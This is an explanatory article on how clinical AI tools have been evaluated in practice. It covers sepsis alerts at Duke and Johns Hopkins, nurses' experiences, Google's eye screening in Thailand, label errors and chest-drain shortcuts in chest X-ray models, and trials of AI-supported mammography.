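The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the doctors trusted it less. One doctor said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, when the doctor had already thought of infection. Researchers later measured the same pattern in Epic's model. Doctors also complained of interruptions and of patients who went to intensive care without any call. The difference in trust may come partly from what each group saw. The nurses followed flagged patients through to a diagnosis and regularly received reports of the programme's successes, while the doctors mostly experienced phone calls. Four of the 15 people interviewed had also helped design the system. In response to the complaints, Duke stopped requiring a call when a doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

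Having a nurse screen the alerts filtered out some unhelpful ones, but it also used up some of the time gained by the early warning. Sandhu and colleagues found that nurses sometimes waited for more results to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to phone.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says that Duke has since doubled its compliance with the three-hour treatment bundle, a set of tests and drugs that septic patients should receive promptly. Sendak and colleagues reported 51% compliance with three main items in the bundle before the launch. Doubling that would exceed 100%, so the institute must be using a stricter measure or a different baseline. Better compliance also doesn't show that more patients survived.

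### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which alerts the treating doctors and nurses directly through the electronic record. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, compared with response rates of 6% to 45% for most other systems. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700, and did not confirm it in the other 17,400 or so. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

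Clinicians may have responded so often because the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. They did this because doctors did not want alerts that they could not check against the patient. An engineer judging the model by how many hours of warning it gave would have considered the delay a loss. The 20 clinicians interviewed at one of the hospitals wanted to be able to see for themselves that something was wrong with the patient, and did not much mind that they couldn't follow the model's calculations.

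A companion study, also published in 2022, compared deaths among septic patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with deaths among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Healthcare Dive quotes the developers' company as saying that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts in time. Mirugwe (2026) calls the study a trial in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, but nobody assigned patients to the two groups. A patient's group depended on how fast clinicians responded, which can itself depend on the patient.

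Suppose the alert has no effect. Of 2,000 septic patients, half are obvious cases, and 10% of them die. The other half have a confusing mixture of illnesses, and 15% of them die. Doctors quickly confirm 800 of the obvious cases but only 400 of the confusing ones. Of the 1,200 patients confirmed quickly, 140 die (11.7%). Of the other 800, 110 die (13.8%). The first group's mortality is 15% lower even though the alert did nothing. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the medical record, but not for how ill a patient looked or how rushed the ward was. MetroHealth avoided this problem by randomly assigning patients to visible or hidden alerts.

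Bayesian Health, a company founded by the Johns Hopkins computer scientist Suchi Saria, sells the commercial version. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency cleared it on 30 April 2026 as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, a standard that doesn't require proof that the device reduces deaths. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* summarises the validation study, which covered 7,732 hospital encounters. The device agreed with the reference diagnosis in 79.4% of sepsis cases (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). The FDA cleared it even though it missed the target, which was for the bottom of that interval to exceed 80%.

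### What nurses report in 2026

The nurses interviewed for Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) objected to tools that hospitals had introduced before anyone had shown that the tools worked on real wards. They said they did not oppose technology itself.

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, described an elderly woman who arrived at the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis flag appeared, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. The woman's kidneys were failing, and rapidly infused fluid could have ended up in her lungs. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine to raise her blood pressure instead. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*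 says the doctor's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital would not discuss the case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

Hart did not dispute the diagnosis. If the woman did have sepsis, an accuracy study would count the alert as a success, even though the treatment it triggered might have killed her. The danger came from tying the prediction to a standard treatment order, and a team that tests only the prediction won't find it.

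Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Staff must evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be very sick. National Nurse (2024), the magazine of the union National Nurses United, reports that Mitchell could spend close to an hour following up false alerts, calling the attending doctor and writing a report. A PPV of about 50% would be excellent for a sepsis model, but an engineer and a nurse who agreed on that figure could still disagree about whether the alerts were worth having. Kaiser replied that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

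These reports come from a small number of people, some of whom have a stake in the outcome. Beebe, who appears in several of the press accounts, represents the California Nurses Association at UC Davis. National Nurse, which also features Beebe and Mitchell, demands the right to bargain over new technology before hospitals select it. In the same issue, Hwang (2024), in *Risky Business*, writes that hospitals are embracing AI "to replace us". When the Scientific American article went to press, 15,000 New York nurses were on strike over staffing and workplace protections. The union's stake is also relevant to its own survey of 1,042 nurses, in which 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Hospitals have interests too, since they have paid for the tools and may hope to save on staff. Nurses also disagree with each other. Nursing leaders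 quoted by the University of California, which includes UC Davis, praise a sepsis model for sparing low-risk patients a laborious protocol.

In 2023 UC Davis began testing the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe found its alerts vague and said nurses were noticing the sickest patients before the sensor did. After about a year the hospital decided not to adopt the device, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

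Beebe and Mitchell said they could sometimes tell a patient was getting worse from signs that never get recorded, such as the look of the skin. Researchers at Columbia University built a model called CONCERN that picks up some of this indirectly, from how often nurses check a patient and what they write down. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients at two health systems, in which the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the tool. This is stronger evidence than TREWS has. Repeating what staff already suspect was a fault in Epic's first model, but it is CONCERN's purpose, because the doctor may not yet know that a nurse is worried.

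### Google's eye-screening model in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness, though early treatment usually prevents this. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it had about 1,500 ophthalmologists when Google began work there. Nurses at local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could grade a photograph in minutes.

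In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the eye-screening model on 25,326 past images from Thailand's national screening programme. It identified 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, with slightly more false alarms. But all the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess, so the test could not show what would happen to patients with unclear photographs.

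Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, watched nurses use the model at 11 clinics. The engineers had designed it to reject unclear photographs, because a guess might miss disease that was damaging a patient's sight. The model rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim or blurred. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected images they thought they could read themselves.

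Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital. For some patients this meant a long journey and a lost day's work, even though their eyes might be healthy. Nurses thought this did more harm than the engineers had allowed for, and some discouraged patients from taking part. One nurse estimated that 40% to 50% of patients declined because they expected to have to travel. The rule was meant to prevent missed disease, but it could lead to more if these patients avoid screening altogether. Those missed cases would not lower the model's measured sensitivity, because the patients would never enter the data.

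The engineers still had good reason to be wary of poor photographs. Mirugwe cites a retinopathy model that had a sensitivity of 87% in validation but only 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, where its specificity fell as low as 14%. This was partly because the cameras used for routine screening produced lower-quality images. Forcing Google's model to grade every picture might have prevented some unnecessary journeys, but it might also have falsely reassured patients who had the disease and sent many who didn't on journeys they didn't need.

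Google's researchers found a better solution by changing the procedure around the model. They had an eye specialist review the rejected photographs alongside the medical record and decide who needed to travel, instead of referring all these patients automatically. The model's standard for rejecting photographs stayed the same, but the change spared some patients the trip by giving the specialist more work.

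*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) later reported clinical results from a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its results, and specificity was about 95% for both. Nearly a third of patients were referred for suspected disease, unreadable photographs or poor vision. The study had no comparison group screened the old way, so it could not establish whether the model prevented vision loss.

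In October 2024 Google announced that it was licensing the model to Perceptra, a Thai company, and to two Indian organisations, Forus Health and AuroLab. Together they aimed to provide six million free screenings over ten years. To find out whether the nurses' objection still holds, the clinics would need to count how many patients they refer because of an unreadable photograph, how many of those patients make the journey, and how many of those who go needed to.

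## Chest X-ray AI: what radiologists found in the training data

The nurses in Thailand found problems that appeared only once the eye-screening model was in their clinics. Radiologists found faults in chest X-ray AI at a much earlier stage, by looking at the images engineers had used to train it. Most of this work took place between 2017 and 2022, and the models involved are now old.

### The claim

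On 17 November 2017 Andrew Ng, the head of Stanford's Machine Learning Group, tweeted that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists". He also asked whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, according to Practical Patient Care. The evidence came from his own group's paper, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which described a 121-layer neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability of pneumonia.

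Stanford researchers trained their pneumonia-detection algorithm on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had recently made public. Each image came with labels for up to 14 findings. Stanford Medicine's *algorithm can diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists* (2017) reported that the group needed just over a month to beat earlier models on all 14.

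For the comparison with humans, four Stanford radiologists read 420 of the X-rays without any information about the patients. The team had no independent record of who had pneumonia, so it scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and scored the model against the same kind of vote. It later revised the paper to correct a scoring method that had been unfair to the radiologists. The revised version used the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

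F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The one radiologist who specialised in chest imaging scored 0.442. A perfect score is 1, so the radiologists often disagreed about which images showed pneumonia.

Some radiologists objected to the word "diagnose" in Ng's tweet. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray together with symptoms such as fever and cough, and often blood tests. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide who became the model's best-known critic, thought the paper itself was carefully worded, since it claimed only that CheXNet detected pneumonia on X-rays.

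### Where the labels came from

Paying radiologists to label more than 100,000 images would have been very expensive. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), who introduced the collection in *ChestX-ray8*, instead used software to search the reports radiologists had already written. The software looked for disease names and applied grammatical rules to discard denials, so that "clear of" followed by three diseases did not count as three diagnoses.

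The NIH team had no correct labels for its own images, so it tested the software on 2,435 hand-annotated reports from another collection. Overall, 90% of the findings the software reported were correct, and it found 91% of those the annotators had marked. For pneumonia, however, only 66% of the findings it reported were correct. The test included just 40 reports of pneumonia and 22 of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. More importantly, it compared the software's reading of each report with a person's, without checking either against the X-rays.

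Oakden-Rayner looked at the X-rays and posted examples of wrong labels on a blog in December 2017. The full audit, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), is reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021). The audit covered 50 randomly chosen images for each finding. Oakden-Rayner judged the labels twice, first accepting any that were plausible, then applying a rule closer to normal practice.

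| Label | Correct in the NIH text check | Correct on the X-ray, generous rule | Correct on the X-ray, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | not checked | 14% | 10% |

The "emphysema" label was mostly wrong because the word has two meanings. Emphysema of the lung is a disease that destroys the air sacs, but 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin.

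Most of the other errors arose because radiologists write reports for doctors who already know the patient, so they leave out findings that are old or irrelevant. A report may say only that nothing has changed since the previous X-ray. Even software that interpreted every sentence correctly would get the wrong label from such a report. Repeat X-rays were very common in the collection. About a tenth of the images came from 151 patients who had more than 50 each.

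Some labels also overlapped. The collection had separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, but radiologists can rarely tell them apart without knowing more about the patient. Oakden-Rayner could not work out why an image had one of these labels rather than another.

The audit was limited by its reliance on one radiologist looking at reduced images, in which the heart was often a solid white shape that hid anything behind it. With 50 images per label, a result of 60% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Oakden-Rayner had also given a much lower estimate of the pneumonia label's accuracy, 30% to 40%, in an online discussion in January 2018. These limits don't make the emphysema label reliable, and the gap between the text check and the images is too large and too consistent to be explained by one radiologist's judgment.

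A technical team could easily have missed these errors, because a model tested on labels from the same source as its training labels scores well by repeating the mistakes in them. Epic's first sepsis model could do the same.

### How the Stanford team replied

Most of the CheXNet team joined that January discussion, along with Oakden-Rayner and about 150 others. Gichoya and Borstelmann report in *Will the computer see you now* that Oakden-Rayner praised the team for its openness and willingness to correct its paper.

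Rajpurkar's main defence, given to Practical Patient Care, was that the criticism of the labels did not apply to the test. Stanford radiologists had labelled the 420 test images by eye. Irvin added that a network can learn useful patterns from imperfect labels. This is a good answer for pneumonia, because errors in the training labels cannot inflate a score based on separate, better labels. But it does not cover the paper's other claim, that CheXNet beat earlier models on all 14 findings, because the team used the NIH software's labels for that comparison.

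A year later, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared the same group's successor model, CheXNeXt, with nine radiologists, using the majority view of three chest specialists as the correct answer. On pneumonia the model's AUROC was 0.85 and the radiologists' was 0.82, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model did significantly better than the radiologists on one finding and significantly worse on three. The group had previously claimed to beat radiologists at detecting pneumonia, and now claimed to match them. The model was much faster, reading the 420 images in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took four hours on average.

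CheXNet scored an AUROC of 0.94 for emphysema against the NIH labels, its best on any finding. CheXNeXt scored 0.70 against the specialists' labels, its worst, while the radiologists scored 0.91. The two models and test sets differed, and the 0.70 is imprecise because there were few cases of emphysema. The team suggested that emphysema is hard to spot because it changes both lungs evenly, and that the training data contained too few examples. But the same pattern would also appear if the model had learned to find air under the skin.

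The group had tried to correct the training labels by having an early set of networks relabel the images. This could add a finding that the NIH software had missed, but it could not remove an incorrect one. X-rays showing air under the skin therefore kept their incorrect emphysema label.

### Chest drains and untreated patients

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the condition itself. The standard example in radiology is the chest drain, a tube that doctors often insert to treat pneumothorax by letting the trapped air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray. In Oakden-Rayner's audit, 80% of the images labelled "pneumothorax" showed a drain. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked. Participants in the January 2018 discussion were already asking whether networks were learning to recognise "pneumothoraces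 or chest tubes".

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a public copy of CheXNet in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019, with a fuller version in 2020). A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients who had not been treated with a chest drain. The team then sorted the test cases by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain most needed a correct diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

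The team calls this problem "hidden stratification": a label covers several distinct groups, and nobody has recorded which case belongs to which. An overall score mostly reflects the largest group. If 800 of 1,000 patients with pneumothorax have drains, for example, the score mostly reflects how well a model detects pneumothorax in those 800.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, with drain (800 patients) | 760 (95%) | 792 (99%) |
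| Caught, without drain (200 patients) | 100 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
| Caught overall | 860 (86%) | 872 (87%) |

An engineer who sees only the bottom row will choose model B because it finds more patients overall. But it misses 20 more untreated patients than model A, while finding 32 more whom doctors have already treated. A larger test set would make the overall figure more precise but just as misleading.

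Rajpurkar and Irvin hoped hospitals would use CheXNet to sort patients so that radiologists read the most urgent X-rays first. That use would make such a fault worse. If a pneumothorax model relied on chest drains, it would move treated patients to the front of the queue and leave some of the untreated ones at the back.

The size of the effect is less certain than the three AUROCs suggest. Weighting the two groups by the reported 80% gives an overall AUROC of 0.91 instead of 0.87, and the 2019 paper does not explain the difference. Wrong labels may also account for part of the gap between the groups. The audit found that only 60% of "pneumothorax" images without a drain really showed one, though that figure probably comes from about ten images. If the model ranked the other 40% no higher than ordinary X-rays, its AUROC on the real untreated cases would be about 0.95, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4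 × 0.5 = 0.77. That assumption is extreme because mislabeled X-rays may still look suspicious, but an evaluator would need to relabel the untreated cases before deciding how dangerous the model was.

There is separate evidence that networks sometimes do use the chest tube. CheXNeXt could produce a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced its answer. In one example that Rajpurkar and colleagues published, it correctly reported a pneumothorax, but the heat map was centred on the tube.

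A model can also perform worse on some subgroups without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It caught 98% of fractures overall but 90% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is also likely to miss.

The team compared three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance, but they will overlook some. They can study a model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but they may not recognise the pattern. Or software can cluster images that the network processes similarly and check whether the network makes more mistakes in some clusters than in others. This clustering method worked quite well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of the images in the cluster with few. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method failed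 to separate the subgroups that a radiologist had already identified. Even when it works, somebody has to look at the images in each cluster and recognise what they have in common.

### The hospital as a shortcut

A network can also use the hospital as a shortcut. Suppose engineers combine 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. Without learning anything about lungs, a network could learn to recognise the first hospital's images, perhaps from the way its scanner renders them, and give them all a high score and the rest a low one. It would then give a high score to 300 of the 310 pneumonia cases (97%) and a low score to 990 of the 1,690 other patients (59%), for an AUROC of 0.78. Within either hospital its AUROC would be 0.5, and it would be of no use to a third hospital.

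John Zech and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in pneumonia models, using X-rays from three collections. Their paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports that in three of five comparisons, the models did better on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data than on X-rays from elsewhere. Zech and colleagues concluded that testing models at those same hospitals "may overstate their likely real-world performance", in a passage quoted by *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021). The 2021 paper also describes a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest scans whose accuracy fell from 88% to 56% on a different set of images.

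External validation can reveal a problem that a radiologist reading one hospital's X-rays would have no reason to suspect. But a drop in a model's score on outside patients does not prove that it used a shortcut, since scores usually fall in such tests.

### What radiologists could not see

Judy Gichoya, a radiologist who had helped organise the 2018 discussion, later led a study that Oakden-Rayner co-authored. It appeared in 2021 as *Reading Race* and in a journal in 2022. The study found that networks could infer patients' recorded race from medical images, but the experts could not say how.

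The researchers found that chest X-rays contain information about patients' recorded race by training networks to predict it and then checking the predictions on images the networks had not seen. Looking harder at the images would not have revealed this, but a test like theirs can show that the information is present even if nobody knows where in the image it is.

The finding does not show that a model for detecting pneumonia uses race. But if doctors have missed a disease more often in one group of patients, more of that group's X-rays will be wrongly labelled "normal", and a network that can recognise the group may learn to give its members lower scores for the disease. A radiologist checking the output one X-ray at a time would probably not notice. An engineer could find the problem by comparing how often the model misses the disease in each group, but would need more accurate labels than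 those used in training.

### Better labels and newer models

Other technical teams accepted much of the radiologists' criticism of the labels. For Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019), panels of radiologists labelled thousands of test images by eye and discussed their disagreements. Google's researchers also worked with radiologists to choose the four findings to label. One was "airspace opacities", a broad category that doesn't require anyone to distinguish pneumonia from consolidation on an X-ray alone.

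Hidden subgroups have proved harder to deal with. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes medical imaging systems that do well on average but fail on important groups of patients, partly because they rely on shortcuts such as site-specific marks or signs of treatment. Developers usually check for such failures by splitting the results by whatever the hospital has recorded, such as age and sex. This check would not have found the chest drains, which were visible in the images but had no label of their own.

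Automatic searches have a weakness too, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training tends to make a network less sensitive to irrelevant differences between images, such as those caused by the scanner's settings. If those differences cause the errors, the affected images may not be in the same cluster, and the search will miss them.

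The old comparisons with radiologists can't be used to judge current models. CheXNet learned from one hospital's archive and shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, while the general-purpose models of 2026 are far larger and have learned from much more varied data. That variety should make it harder for a model to rely on the quirks of a single hospital. It may do less to stop a model from relying on chest drains to identify pneumothorax, because hospitals everywhere use drains to treat it.

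A hospital considering a new model could repeat the drain test fairly easily. It would need a set of untreated pneumothoraces that radiologists had confirmed, and it would report the model's sensitivity on those cases separately. A good result would still not show that patients fare better with the model than without it. Showing that would require a trial like the ones researchers have since run in breast screening.

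## AI in breast screening: radiologists' doubts put to trial

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, sometimes including a biopsy. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, while European guidelines recommend two.

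Since 1998, American radiologists have had software to help them read mammograms. The early kind, computer-aided detection (CAD), spread quickly but turned out not to help. Modern AI has done much better in a large randomised trial, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram. Developers now want AI to read some mammograms without a radiologist.

### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved it in 1998. Its use grew rapidly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began covering it in 2001, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. Radiologists came to use it on almost three-quarters of American screening mammograms. MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* reports that Joshua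 Fenton of UC Davis and colleagues called the evidence for its benefit only "tentative" and thought it had spread partly because insurers paid for it.

In 2007 Fenton's team published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had installed computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. With CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and positive predictive value from 4.1% to 3.2%, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but the rate of cancer detection did not change. The drop in specificity means recalling 128 of every 1,000 women without cancer instead of 98.

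Later studies found less harm but still no benefit. In 2011 Fenton's team looked at 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell by only half a percentage point with CAD, and sensitivity did not change. In 2015 other researchers compared digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and the radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. None of these studies assigned CAD at random, so the clinics that bought it may have differed from the others. But a large benefit would have been hard to miss in so many mammograms, and by then CAD was costing more than $400 million a year.

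CAD marked real cancers, but also many harmless spots. Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software marks all five tumours along with two harmless spots per woman. An engineer testing the software by itself would record a sensitivity of 100%. A radiologist working alone would have found four of the tumours, and to find the fifth has to take seriously one mark out of about 2,000. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss nearly all the marks will probably dismiss that one too, and following up more of them would mean recalling many healthy women.

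### Why radiologists were cautious about modern AI

Modern screening software uses neural networks and can score how suspicious a whole mammogram is, as well as mark parts of it. A screening programme can use the score to decide how many radiologists should read the image, which was not possible when software only produced marks.

The Radiological Society of North America gave several reasons for caution in a letter to the FDA (RSNA (2026)). When imaging AI fails, a finding goes unreported with no visible sign of a fault, and the patient is diagnosed late. Many radiology practices say that models perform worse on their own patients than expected, and small changes in software or input data can later alter the results. Developers have trained most imaging models on past images alone, and prospective trials remain scarce. Some chest X-ray models had already scored well by relying on a shortcut.

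*AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes two radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania who want AI to take over paperwork and leave reading images to people. They have also started a company to ease radiologists' workload. Blackstone, also a physician, objects that "paperwork never missed a cancer" and cites a Swedish trial as evidence that AI should help read the images.

### The MASAI trial

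The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the software to help spot suspicious areas. After the first 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) checked that the AI group was not finding fewer cancers than the control group, and continued the trial.

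AI-supported reading cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If two radiologists each read the mammograms of 100 women, they do 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly 12 of every 100 women had a second reader, if we ignore extra readings to settle disagreements. This method cannot cut the work by more than half, because one radiologist still reads every woman's mammograms.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
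|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms, a result never achieved with CAD in ordinary clinics. The score probably helped by directing the second reader to the few mammograms most likely to show cancer, but the trial cannot separate that effect from that of the marks.

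### Interval cancers and overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Doctors call finding these cancers overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery. A screening programme's detection rate rises by the same amount whether the extra cancers it finds are harmless or dangerous.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers found in MASAI point to a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is weak evidence against overdiagnosis, since a cancer that was never going to cause harm would probably also be small and confined to the breast.

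Interval cancers provide a better test. These are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and women are more likely to die of them, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. The interval cancer rate should fall if AI-supported reading catches dangerous cancers early, but stay the same if the extra cancers it catches are harmless, because those would not have caused symptoms.

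*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a 12% lower rate of interval cancer in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was at least acceptably close to double reading, and they found that it was. They had not recruited enough women to show that it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates this result by reporting that AI "reduces the rate" of later diagnoses by 12%.

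The figures for the more dangerous types are encouraging but uncertain. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 43 invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other group, excluding luminal A cancers, which usually grow slowly. If the reading method made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in nine.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it cannot rule out overdiagnosis either. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, using rates per 1,000 women, this gives

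6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Now suppose that all the extra cancers were harmless, so that the interval rate stayed at 1.76. Sensitivity would still have risen to

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%

About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if the AI had helped nobody.

Per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening and about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 1.2 could be cancers that the next screening would have caught at a later stage, which would be a benefit, or they could be overdiagnosed. Comparing the groups at their next screening would help to show which, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI had mostly found them earlier. Showing an effect on deaths would take much longer.

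MASAI tested one product, and newer versions may not improve on its most important result. *Performance across different versions* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in the trial, with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. An engineer who tested only on cancers found at screening would see a clear improvement, even though the software had become no better at flagging cancers that radiologists missed.

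The trial also compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so it is less informative for American clinics, where there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced the first European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software does not classify as clearly normal. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports Vara's estimate that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save much more work than MASAI's method.

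Vara says its AI model alone would not have won certification. The company also built a system that monitors mammography equipment and daily performance signals at each site, and returns a site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits. This should catch changes in the images caused by a new scanner. Missed cancers are harder to catch, because nobody knows about them until a woman develops symptoms or has her next screening.

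Vara also cites PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women. But as Constantin points out, it tested a different way of using the software. Radiologists still read the mammograms. Such a study can show how many cancers radiologists found in images the software classified as normal, which is useful evidence, but it does not test leaving those images unread.

In the Norwegian data, 12.9% of the cancers found at screening had Transpara 1.7 scores below 10. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would still have read those mammograms and might have found the cancers, but a programme that left them all unread would have missed them. Vara's software, a different product, clears only mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, so it could miss a far smaller share of cancers. A radiologist deciding whether to trust it would need to know that share for the threshold in use.

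A British trial called EDITH, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is testing the more modest step of replacing the second of two readers with AI, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### The petition to skip premarket review

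In the United States, the argument has been over how much evidence the FDA should see before radiology software goes on sale. Most such software needs 510(k) clearance, which is based on its similarity to an existing product. On 22 October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of detection, diagnosis and triage software from this requirement. Under the proposal, a company that already had clearance for one such product could sell others without a new 510(k), provided it monitored them after launch and supplied them only to sites that trained their users.

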